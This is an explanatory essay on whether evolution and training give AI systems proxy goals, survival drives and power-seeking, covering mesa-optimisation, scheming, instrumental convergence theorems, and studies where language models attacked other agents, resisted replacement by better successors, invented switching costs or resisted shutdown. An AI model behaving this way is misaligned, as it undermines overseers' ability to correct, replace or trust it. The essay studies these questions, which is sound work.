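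Samuelson and Swinkels argue that improving the agent's beliefs instead would be much harder for evolution. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a huge number of coordinated changes. They estimate that basic grammar, some of which humans seem to know innately, would fill a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. They also cite the economist Arthur Robson's point that an agent that found only descendants rewarding would have very few results to learn from, since births are rare and come long after the actions that led to them.

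The model also predicts that selection will produce conflicting desires. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt and poor information about the chance of famine next year. It then helps to want a steak strongly when it is within reach, and less strongly when getting it requires a dangerous trip. Evolution can achieve this by making it unpleasant to see a steak and not eat it. A person built this way may put cashews back in the pantry to avoid the temptation, even though they would enjoy eating them. A single list of outcomes, each with a fixed value, would describe such an agent badly.

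The theorem covers one decision in a very simple world and assumes that the agent cannot adapt how it forms beliefs to each situation. Within that world, it shows that proxies can be the best design available, and that some of the conflict in human motives need not come from evolutionary mistakes or a recent change in the environment.

### Experiments with built-in rewards

In computer simulations, researchers can choose the selection target and then see what reward serves it best. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether an agent could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Their agents inherited the starting weights of two neural networks: an action network, which selected the agent's actions, and an evaluation network, which scored how good its situation was. Each agent learned during its life by adjusting its actions based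 on those scores. The researchers did not specify which situations were good, but a population whose evaluation networks favoured useless situations would learn useless behaviour and die out.

Populations with both evolution and learning were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than those with only one. The agents learned from their own inherited sense of what was good, which evolution had shaped only through its effects on survival and reproduction. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) used their own simulations of evolving agents to argue that learning can help an animal only if it has an inborn way to evaluate its actions, which has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

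Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) measured the gap between reward and fitness in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments. In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these locations varied between environments. Eating removed the agent's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

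The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave the agent a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was as follows.

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the small difference between the first two rows mattered most. This difference made thirst slightly unpleasant in itself, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, and 0.04 worked best. With some other reward functions, agents found relief from thirst so rewarding that they kept drinking and ate too little.

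In a second experiment, the agent could open two boxes that sometimes contained food. In one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no immediate benefit. When the food arrived, they immediately started eating at close to their full rate, while agents whose reward was based only on fitness still had to learn what boxes were for. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity.

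Follow-up work in 2010 added agents that build a model of their surroundings, and environments where an agent's current observations don't include everything it needs to know. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary search and also found some reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did.

These results fit Samuelson and Swinkels's theory well, because the agents' limits explain why the proxies helped. Singh and colleagues' learning method will eventually find the best behaviour for whatever reward it is given. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating should therefore learn to fetch water as a means to food, without any dislike of thirst, but the agent's life was too short for it to learn this. However, the grid worlds are tiny, and Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a list, so the experiments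 show which rewards selection would favour but not how easily evolution would find them.

### Learned optimisation

The same argument applies to trained networks. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set it out in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the source of much of the vocabulary researchers still use. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. Gradient training is an optimiser whose goal is the training score. The network it produces may be a collection of fixed responses, or it may be an optimiser itself, which they call a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "inside"). A mesa-optimiser has its own goal, which need not match the training score.

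They expect learned search to be more likely when a task is varied. A network that plays one short game can store a good response to every position. One that faces millions of unfamiliar situations may do better by storing a goal and a way of planning for it. Humans, for example, evolved to feel hunger and to plan how to get food, which now includes going to the fridge.

A version of the dirt-collecting robot with a network large enough to plan could learn to want a full dustbag, even though its training score is the dirt it removes from the floor. Both goals lead to the same behavior in the training room, so training doesn't correct the robot. If its owner lets it into the garden, it may dig up the flower beds to fill its bag. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned because its goal fits the training score only in situations like those in training. They also describe a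 more dangerous case, which is essentially what Carlsmith calls scheming.

The video game agent that learned to go right, when its score depended on collecting a coin, shows that gradient training can produce proxies. It is weaker evidence of learned optimisation, because a network with a fixed habit of going right, and no internal search or represented goal, would behave much the same in those levels.

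Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a powerful AI's preferences would be related to its training in too tangled a way for anyone to predict them. One of their examples is the sweetener sucralose. Someone who knew only that human ancestors had been selected for finding energy would hardly predict that their descendants would manufacture a substance that tastes like a source of energy but has almost no calories. Watching those ancestors would not have revealed that they would want sucralose either, because they could not make it.

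In this example the agent changes the environment itself, whereas in the sweet fruit example the environment changed by chance. A more capable agent can look for things that satisfy its taste better than anything it met in training, so the gap between proxy and target can grow with capability even if the agent's values stay the same. But this example doesn't show that every proxy leads to such a strange result, and Yudkowsky and Soares need much more than this to conclude that the outcome would be fatal to humans.

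### Whether a genome is like a set of weights

The first objection to the analogy is that it compares the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2021 that evolution is a poor model of how people will build advanced AI. Evolution selected genomes, and a genome builds a brain that then learns for decades. A person's knowledge and most of their particular wants come from that learning. In AI, the closest counterpart to the genome is the code engineers write, including the network's architecture, learning rule and reward, and the counterpart to an adult brain is the trained network.

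On this view, we should ask how closely an adult's values match the rewards their brain produced as they grew up, rather than whether humans want to maximise their fitness. They probably match in part. People generally like what their brains have rewarded, but many also avoid a drug they know would be intensely rewarding. Byrnes does not conclude that trained agents will be safe, since an agent's values can also depart from its reward during a single lifetime of learning.

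The small size of the genome strengthens this objection. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Genes can connect a reward to a sensor on the tongue because they build both. Attaching a reward to the idea of genetic fitness is much harder, because the brain forms that idea late, if at all, in a pattern of connections that differs from person to person. Gradient training avoids this difficulty because it adjusts every weight, including those that connect the network's learned concepts to its behaviour.

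Quintin Pope, who criticised counting arguments in an essay with Belrose, raised another objection in 2023. He argued that each person starts learning from scratch, whereas people often describe humans as if a single agent had been trained on the savannah and then released into a world of ice cream. A modern child eats ice cream, gets a strong reward from it and learns to like it, as one would expect of any learner. Its ancestors would not have had the same wants. We would likewise expect an AI to like ice cream if its developers gave it a large reward for eating it.

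Pope is right about how a taste for ice cream develops, so that taste is not an example of a trained mind behaving oddly in a new environment. It still illustrates the risk of writing a reward function for one environment and using it in another. The genome's reward for sweetness worked on the savannah and now produces learners who damage their health. A company that reused an old reward on new tasks would run a similar risk. Separately, once training stops, an AI model is a single agent that learned in one environment and acts in another. This was true of the game-playing agent when the researchers moved the coin, and that experiment shows, without relying on evolution, that proxies can cause trouble in this situation.

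### Reward as a force that shapes the agent

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people misunderstand what reward does in reinforcement learning. In most methods, reward is only a number in the training program, although the word suggests something pleasant that the agent wants to get. In GRPO, for example, the language model never receives the scores of its answers. The update strengthens the processing that led to the higher-scoring answers, and this processing need not have involved any thought of reward.

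Turner gives a simpler reason why an agent need not value what it was selected for. The agent will tend to value whatever it was thinking about when it succeeded, so an agent that was thinking about coins when it was rewarded may come to care about coins.

But the same view makes the argument much less pessimistic. If agents do not automatically want reward, an agent that doesn't want it has not gone wrong. Designers usually want an agent that cares about helping its users, not about a number in their program. They may get one if reward consistently strengthens processing that is about helping. On this account, an agent that wanted only its training score would be a failure, even though it would match its selection target perfectly.

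Turner's argument does not rule out that some agents come to want reward. A capable agent may learn that it is in training, work out what will score well, and do it, and training would strengthen this way of thinking whenever it succeeded. Language models that hack their rewards may be partway to wanting reward, although hacking alone does not reveal what they want. How often this happens depends on what the agent knows and on how often thinking about the score earns a higher score than thinking about the task. An agent that has already learned the intended task well gains little by thinking about its score, unless the scoring is wrong.

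### How far people have moved from their ancestors' goals

Some critics accept the comparison with evolution but dispute what happened to humans. They deny that evolution ever selected for fitness in the way that engineers train a network to classify pictures. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait keeps changing, so there was no steady pressure towards one goal that organisms could have failed to adopt. Dark peppered moths did better than light ones in England's polluted cities, and light ones did better again when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with an antidote. Once every surviving rival is immune, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote too, and the toxin becomes useful again.

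Selection did consistently favour certain human desires, and people still have them. They include the desires to have sex, to have children and to protect them, as well as many competing desires. Contraception is less of a break with the past than it seems, because people have always limited the size of their families. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different cultures treat children, reports that the Ache, who forage in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three per family. Fieldwork published in 1984 recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia. Foragers, whose children are a burden for years, have smaller families than farmers, whose children soon begin to work. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people had no children and wanted none.

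These critics draw a mildly encouraging lesson for AI. Humans were selected to care about their children, among many other things, and they still do in a world their ancestors would not recognise. An agent trained steadily towards one aim might keep it even more reliably.

Defenders of the analogy can accept nearly all of this, because they claim only that old desires stay the same while their consequences change. Birth rates below replacement level in many countries are one such consequence. Defenders add that the behaviour that training rewards can also change. For example, a network that learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself earns rewards for a simple trick until the copies learn to counter it. Critics reply that all those rewards still push the network towards winning positions, whereas selection sometimes favours bacteria that make a toxin and sometimes favours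 those that stop making it.

Much of this disagreement goes away when we separate two claims. The cautious claim is that an agent keeps the values its training gave it, and that these may lead to unintended results when circumstances change. The human evidence supports this, and some of the critics explicitly accept it. The bolder claim is that an agent's behaviour will become unrecognisable by the standards of its training. Humans are poor evidence for this, because an ancestor would find a typical parent in 2026 odd in many ways but would recognise the parent's feelings for their child.

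### Hanson's case for agents that want descendants

The economist Robin Hanson expects proxies to be temporary. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that selection favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible relative to their rivals. So far, humans do this roughly, through a mess of habits and desires they barely understand. But what selection favours can be described briefly in abstract terms, and creatures that can think abstractly and live in varied, changing environments could use that description to work out what to do in each new situation. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

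Hanson applies this to both artificial and biological descendants, and thinks it holds in nearly any environment that allows enough selection. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour agents that were good at winning its approval, and they would seek approval in order to have descendants. If whole communities reproduced as units, their members would value the reproduction of the community and of its parts. Hanson sees no escape except to stop or drastically slow evolution, which would take a powerful government covering the whole civilisation, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot. He allows that there may be stable situations in which the agents that reproduce most also serve other values, but doubts that these situations would last.

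Samuelson and Swinkels's model partly supports Hanson. An agent that judges its situation perfectly does best in the model if it cares only about success, and the animal with a sweet tooth loses to a rival that cares only about success and judges correctly 95% of the time. Yudkowsky also concedes that a billion more years of natural selection might produce beings obsessed with reproduction, so he and Hanson mostly disagree about how long proxies last.

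Hanson's argument has a gap, though, which his own wording points to. Selection favours agents that behave as if they wanted descendants, whether or not they do. An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with music would first need many successors that share its taste, so for a very long time it would act just like an agent that wanted successors for their own sake. Selection would begin to distinguish the two only when the first agent used resources for music that it could have used for copies. If it keeps postponing the music, it may survive indefinitely with a value that never affects what it does. Hanson's prediction about how agents will behave is therefore more secure than his prediction about what they will know they want.

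By his argument, an evolutionary search that lasted long enough, with sufficiently capable agents in sufficiently varied environments, would produce agents that want to be copied. These agents would no longer value proxies for being copied, but they still would not want what the designer had in mind when writing the score.

### What survives for evolved agents

Most of the original case holds for evolutionary search, because scores cannot distinguish a proxy from the target while both lead to the same behaviour. The theory and the grid-world experiments both indicate that agents with limited knowledge often do better with a built-in preference for intermediate goals. Hanson's argument also doesn't apply to most searches that engineers run, because they are far too short and their environments are too uniform.

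The relevance of the human example depends on what the search changes. If the search evolves a reward or an evaluation network and leaves the agent to learn from it, as Ackley and Littman did, the agent's values form in two stages, as human values do. If it changes the weights of a network that does no further learning, there is no second stage. Byrnes's objection is then weaker, because the search acts directly on the agent's final behaviour, but the agent also can't adapt to a changed world by learning during its lifetime.

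### What survives for trained agents

Gradient training, like evolution, can produce an agent whose goal matches the intended one in training but leads to different behavior later. The other main reason to expect proxies, that the agent can't understand the real goal, is weaker for language models. Evolution had to give animals a taste for sugar because they could not understand nutrition. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about what people want before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a connection to a concept the model already has. This reason applies much better to a network that starts from random weights, such as the agent that learned to go right.

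A model can understand what people want without wanting it, and a model with some other goal may keep that goal if it behaves well enough in training. Human evolution gives little help in estimating how likely this is, because no ancestral human knew what natural selection favoured, whereas developers can describe their intentions to a model in plain words.

Proxies in trained agents also need not be permanent. Developers can put the proxy and the target in different places, see which one the agent follows, and train it again, as the researchers did with the coin. No one oversaw natural selection to make this kind of correction when people ate too much sugar. But developers can do this only for proxies they have thought of, and only if the agent shows what it values during testing.

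## Self-preservation and the pursuit of power

An agent's particular values may be hard to predict, but many researchers expect agents with very different values to want to keep operating and to gain power over their surroundings. Selection can build in these motives because agents that have them last longer and leave more copies. An agent that plans can also arrive at them by reasoning that it cannot get what it wants after someone switches it off.

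Suppose the dirt-collecting robots work near a staircase. A robot that falls down the stairs breaks and collects nothing more, so evolutionary search favours robots that turn away from the edge. These robots have a built-in tendency to avoid falling, even though they cannot represent it with only twenty numbers. A more capable robot may want to survive because it wants clean floors and predicts that it could not clean them if it broke.

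The two robots behave alike until survival stops being useful. A built-in drive persists even when it serves no goal, but one derived from a goal should vanish once it no longer serves that goal. If someone lays a ramp over the stairs and all the remaining dirt is at the bottom, the first robot will still turn away, much as the animal with a sweet tooth kept eating worthless fruit, but the second will drive down. The second robot should also agree if its owner offers to replace it with one that cleans better, since the floors will be cleaner without it.

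A planner would still resist a replacement with different aims, such as one that polished the floors but left the dirt. Selection favors survival only to the extent that lasting longer leads to more copies. If the program scores each robot after one minute, a robot that falls downstairs in the last second loses almost none of its score. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and natural selection has not changed this.

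### Survival as a means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that rational agents with many different goals would adopt some of the same subgoals, including self-preservation, because these subgoals make later success more likely. Nick Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its usual form in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He defined a subgoal as convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such subgoals.

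Other means on the usual list are resources, information, better reasoning and keeping one's present goals. For example, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that most or all of these means are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence outcomes.

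The argument requires an agent to understand that someone might shut it down and to have some way of preventing it, but not to fear death or wish to dominate. It therefore doesn't apply to the twenty-number robots, and applies only weakly to systems that plan a few steps ahead.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. Its main idea is easiest to see in a very small example.

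Suppose a machine can end up in one of four final states. It reaches one by shutting down and the other three by staying on. We don't know what it wants, so we draw the value of each state independently from the same distribution. Each state then has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best, so staying on is the right choice three times out of four. If staying on could lead to any of 999 final states and shutting down to only one, staying on would be right 99.9% of the time.

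The theorem does not require random values. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest value goes to the shutdown state in 6 of these and to one of the other states in the remaining 18. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean a majority of the rearrangements of any given reward function.

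They define the power of a position as, roughly, the average value an agent could get from it across many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth 1/2 on average and the best of the three other states is worth 3/4, so a machine that stays on has more power.

The full theorem concerns Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, and it aims to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who lives can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying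 alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

These conditions are demanding because the agent has to see the complete state of its world, choose perfectly, and be extremely patient. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can't see everything, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many imperfect decision procedures, as long as changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another.

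We can't infer from either result which reward function or setting an agent will have. Counting every rearrangement equally is like counting every goal equally, but training may strongly favour a few goals. For example, a developer who rewards a machine for switching off on request is deliberately choosing one of the 6 unusual orders.

### Costs and competing goals

In the four-state case, staying on is also free. Suppose instead that the machine has to resist its owners to stay on, at a cost c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. With independent values spread evenly over that scale, the chance that staying on is still worthwhile is

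3/4 − c + c⁴/4

This is 75% when resistance means giving up nothing, about 50% when it means giving up a quarter of the scale, and about 27% when it means giving up half. The tendency towards survival remains, but it leads to action less often when more must be given up.

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow focuses his criticism on the drawbacks of pursuing power. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, and we learn nothing about agents from saying so. Gallow accepts that some means are convergent, including choices that leave more choices for later, but he doesn't think that power-seeking in general is one of them.

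Tarsney replies that a simple result can still be informative. He describes a position by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from it, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), but nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the set in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can generally do nothing and so produce the same results as if it had been destroyed.

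Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict what an unknown agent will probably do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 5 in 6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 1 in 2 chance instead of 1 in 3. So neither option gives more power in a sense that fits both agents' preferences.

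Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can achieve almost any goal more easily. It may predict little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet life. He also notes that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

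*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve a goal. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. A promotion might help a teacher pay for nearly everything she wants, but she may turn it down to spend more time with her children. Likewise, a machine that would benefit from disempowering humanity might care too much about the consequences to do it.

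The case that an agent's other goals would lead it to preserve itself is stronger than the case that they would lead it to take control from people. Staying on often takes little effort and keeps nearly all of the agent's options open. Taking control takes a lot of effort and harms many things that an agent trained on human preferences might value, so we would need to know much more about the agent to predict that it would try.

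### Machines that did not evolve

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines have no survival instinct because they never had to evolve one. In their view, humans seek dominance because natural selection rewarded it, and intelligence alone does not create that desire. The writer S. Abbas Raza had similarly argued in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine purposes of its own. He expected designers to choose an AI's values, and he excluded artificial life from his argument.

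This is a good objection to the assumption that intelligence brings ambition with it. However, it applies only to built-in drives, and a planner that never evolved could still derive a reason to avoid shutdown from the goals its designers gave it. If anything, the objection implies that machines that did evolve would be more likely to have survival drives. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that evolvable AI might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. How far markets or open competition will subject AI systems to such selection is a separate question.

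Reinforcement learning can select for persistence even without evolution. A coding agent that stops early usually earns no reward, so training may strengthen habits of working around obstacles to finishing a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that has studied shutdown resistance, suggested that such training on mathematics and coding may partly explain their results.

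### Heylighen's argument from self-maintenance

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that living things have values and machines do not. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if this process stops. Some conditions therefore help it and others harm it, which Heylighen takes to be the origin of value. Evolved proxies for what is good or bad for the organism, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, help keep this process going.

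A language model does not maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops, and engineers repair the supply. It produces answers for people, who also supply its goals. Heylighen says that people select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects these systems to be eager to please rather than domineering. He argues that a machine would have to maintain itself to have drives of its own. He thinks researchers may be able to simulate the evolution of self-maintaining networks, so his argument allows for built-in drives in evolved machines.

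This part of the argument does not answer the derived route. An agent that fetches coffee for somebody else has as much reason to avoid being broken on the way as one that wants the coffee for itself. People who select systems for usefulness could also choose one that completes tasks but has learned to resist interruptions.

Heylighen has a separate argument against instrumental convergence, based on the frame problem, which is the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without examining every possible consequence of every action. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and every human being, along with all the ways its solutions might interfere with one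 another. Heylighen concludes that no agent could maximise a single goal in this way.

In his view, language models avoid the frame problem because they continue text in ways that are plausible given what people have written. Human knowledge and values together narrow what they consider. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that plausible.

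The frame problem rules out a perfect maximiser, which is a fair objection to applying the power-seeking theorem directly to real agents, but an agent can avoid shutdown without being perfect. Chess programs beat the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, and recognising that shutdown would interrupt a task may take only one step of reasoning. When an agent can't work out the consequences of its actions, keeping its resources and options takes little computation and often helps, so the frame problem may make these convergent means more attractive.

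Heylighen's account of language models suggests another source of survival motives. He accepts that models absorb human values from text, and survival is one of the things humans value most. Stories, diaries and histories are full of people who lie, flee or fight to stay alive, and science fiction has many machines that do the same. If a model continues a situation in whatever way human writing makes plausible, it may well continue a story about a computer facing shutdown by having the computer resist. Such a motive would come indirectly from natural selection, because evolution built it into the writers and the model learned it from what they wrote.

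A copied motive should differ from the other two in what triggers it. Like a built-in drive, it might appear even when survival serves no goal. But it should also depend heavily on the prompt's wording, because that determines which kind of text the model continues.

### Agents in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving one step used two units of energy and standing still used one. An energy source supplied 50 units, and producing an offspring required 150. Agents could share energy with neighbours or kill them and take their energy, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt included these rules but no goal. Agents run by GPT-4o-mini still reproduced when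 energy was plentiful, and their population grew exponentially.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy source. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to collect treasure within 20 steps and warned it that the poison on the way would soon kill it.

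| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Compliance with the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

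When there was a safe path to the treasure, every model complied 100% of the time except GPT-4o-mini, which complied 50% of the time. In the test without food, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials and never attacked.

All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then be five trials out of six, so small differences between the models mean little. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

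The poison results are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 and the other fully compliant models advanced only about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. If most of them died before reaching the treasure, refusing to cross was a sensible response to an impossible task and is weak evidence of a survival instinct.

The attacks are more informative because those agents had no task from which to derive a drive to survive, unless they inferred from the rules about energy, killing and death that they were supposed to survive. They may well have inferred this, since the prompt reads much like the instructions for a survival game. GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. But a drive that mostly disappears after one added sentence looks more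 like a text pattern triggered by the original wording.

The researchers' explanation is that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models learn when they learn to predict text. The study therefore fits the built-in route better than the derived one, if drives copied from human writers count as built in. It does not show that the models' own training selected them for survival.

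### Models facing a better successor

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test much like the offer to replace a cleaning robot with a better one. They gave a model the test scores of a deployed AI system and a possible replacement, whose average score was up to five percentage points higher. The model advised on the upgrade twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended the system it was playing both times.

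Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. Models often invented switching costs when they played the old system, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close. In a variant of the test, some models defended the old system even when it was a known security risk.

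An agent that valued its own survival only as a means to the best result for the company would give the same advice in both roles. More reasoning should also strengthen a derived drive, if it has any effect, because the agent would have more opportunity to see how survival helps. Here, more reasoning usually lowered the rate, which for one Qwen model was 76.6% in the standard version and 33.2% in the reasoning version. These results are evidence against the derived route, at least if the models accepted the company's interests as their goal.

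These results are less decisive about what the models want, because a model told to play a deployed system may argue for it much as a lawyer argues for a client. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as neutral outsiders. The models agreed with their neutral judgements more often when playing the replacement than when playing the old system, which suggests that resistance to replacement caused most of the inconsistency. When the scores were close, however, one model's neutral judgements mostly favoured the old system, so some of its bias in those cases came from promoting itself as the replacement.

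Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced the rate by 9 points in the standard Qwen model and by 17 in the reasoning version. A planner might accept such a successor because the two would probably share goals, but a model imitating human attitudes to continuity could do the same. Low rates are also ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared itself with real competitors, it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores, which looks more like deference than good judgement. The researchers caution that they measured choices rather than motives, and that reasoning models sometimes notice they are being tested.

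*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that text can teach self-preservation. The researchers fine-tuned models on single answers that treated continued operation as worth protecting. In one, the model said that it was not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested the models in 36 conversations of up to eight turns, and another model scored each conversation for self-preservation. Training on answers rewritten to include this personal stake produced the strongest self-preservation. Nobody had selected the models for survival, and the examples did not require them to work out why survival would help with a goal.

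*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a case where a derived motive is easier to imagine. An AI agent managed a company's financial records under the threat that it would lose its position if the company kept making losses. The study found that models that behaved well under normal conditions could take risky actions under this threat. The paper links the misconduct to a self-preservation "persona vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and suggests that developers could use it to detect and reduce such behaviour. If the pattern is active whether or not survival helps with the task, that would be evidence that the motive is built in or copied rather than derived.

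Shutdown experiments are also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, who put 16 models through staged crises. Some models resisted shutdown, but some of these reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests, and a harmful act was the only option that preserved their goal. The models may therefore have been solving the immediate problem. The review also notes that such crises do not test slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance. A capable planner with a derived drive would be most likely to use those slower strategies.

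## Controlled breeding and open competition

A built-in drive to survive evolves only if something selects for it. Companies already copy AI systems that sell and retire those that don't, and some researchers expect this kind of selection to make AI systems selfish, as it did many animals. Others reply that people have bred animals for thousands of years and often ended up with docile ones. The two sides disagree about who will control the copying of AI systems, and about whether that control would be enough to prevent selfishness.

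### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population have different traits.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect those rates.

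None of these conditions requires genes, or even life. Suppose a company runs fifty versions of a customer-service agent, keeps the ones that sell most and bases next month's versions on them. If the versions differ in ways that affect sales, and the new ones inherit those differences, the agents meet all three conditions. If some versions sold more only because they happened to get easier customers, their successors would have no advantage and the agents would not improve.

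The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in the average value of a trait over one round of reproduction:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is its fitness (its number of successors), and w̄ is the average fitness. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The second term covers differences between individuals and their own successors, such as those due to mutation or redesign. Δz is that difference for each individual, and E is an average over the population.

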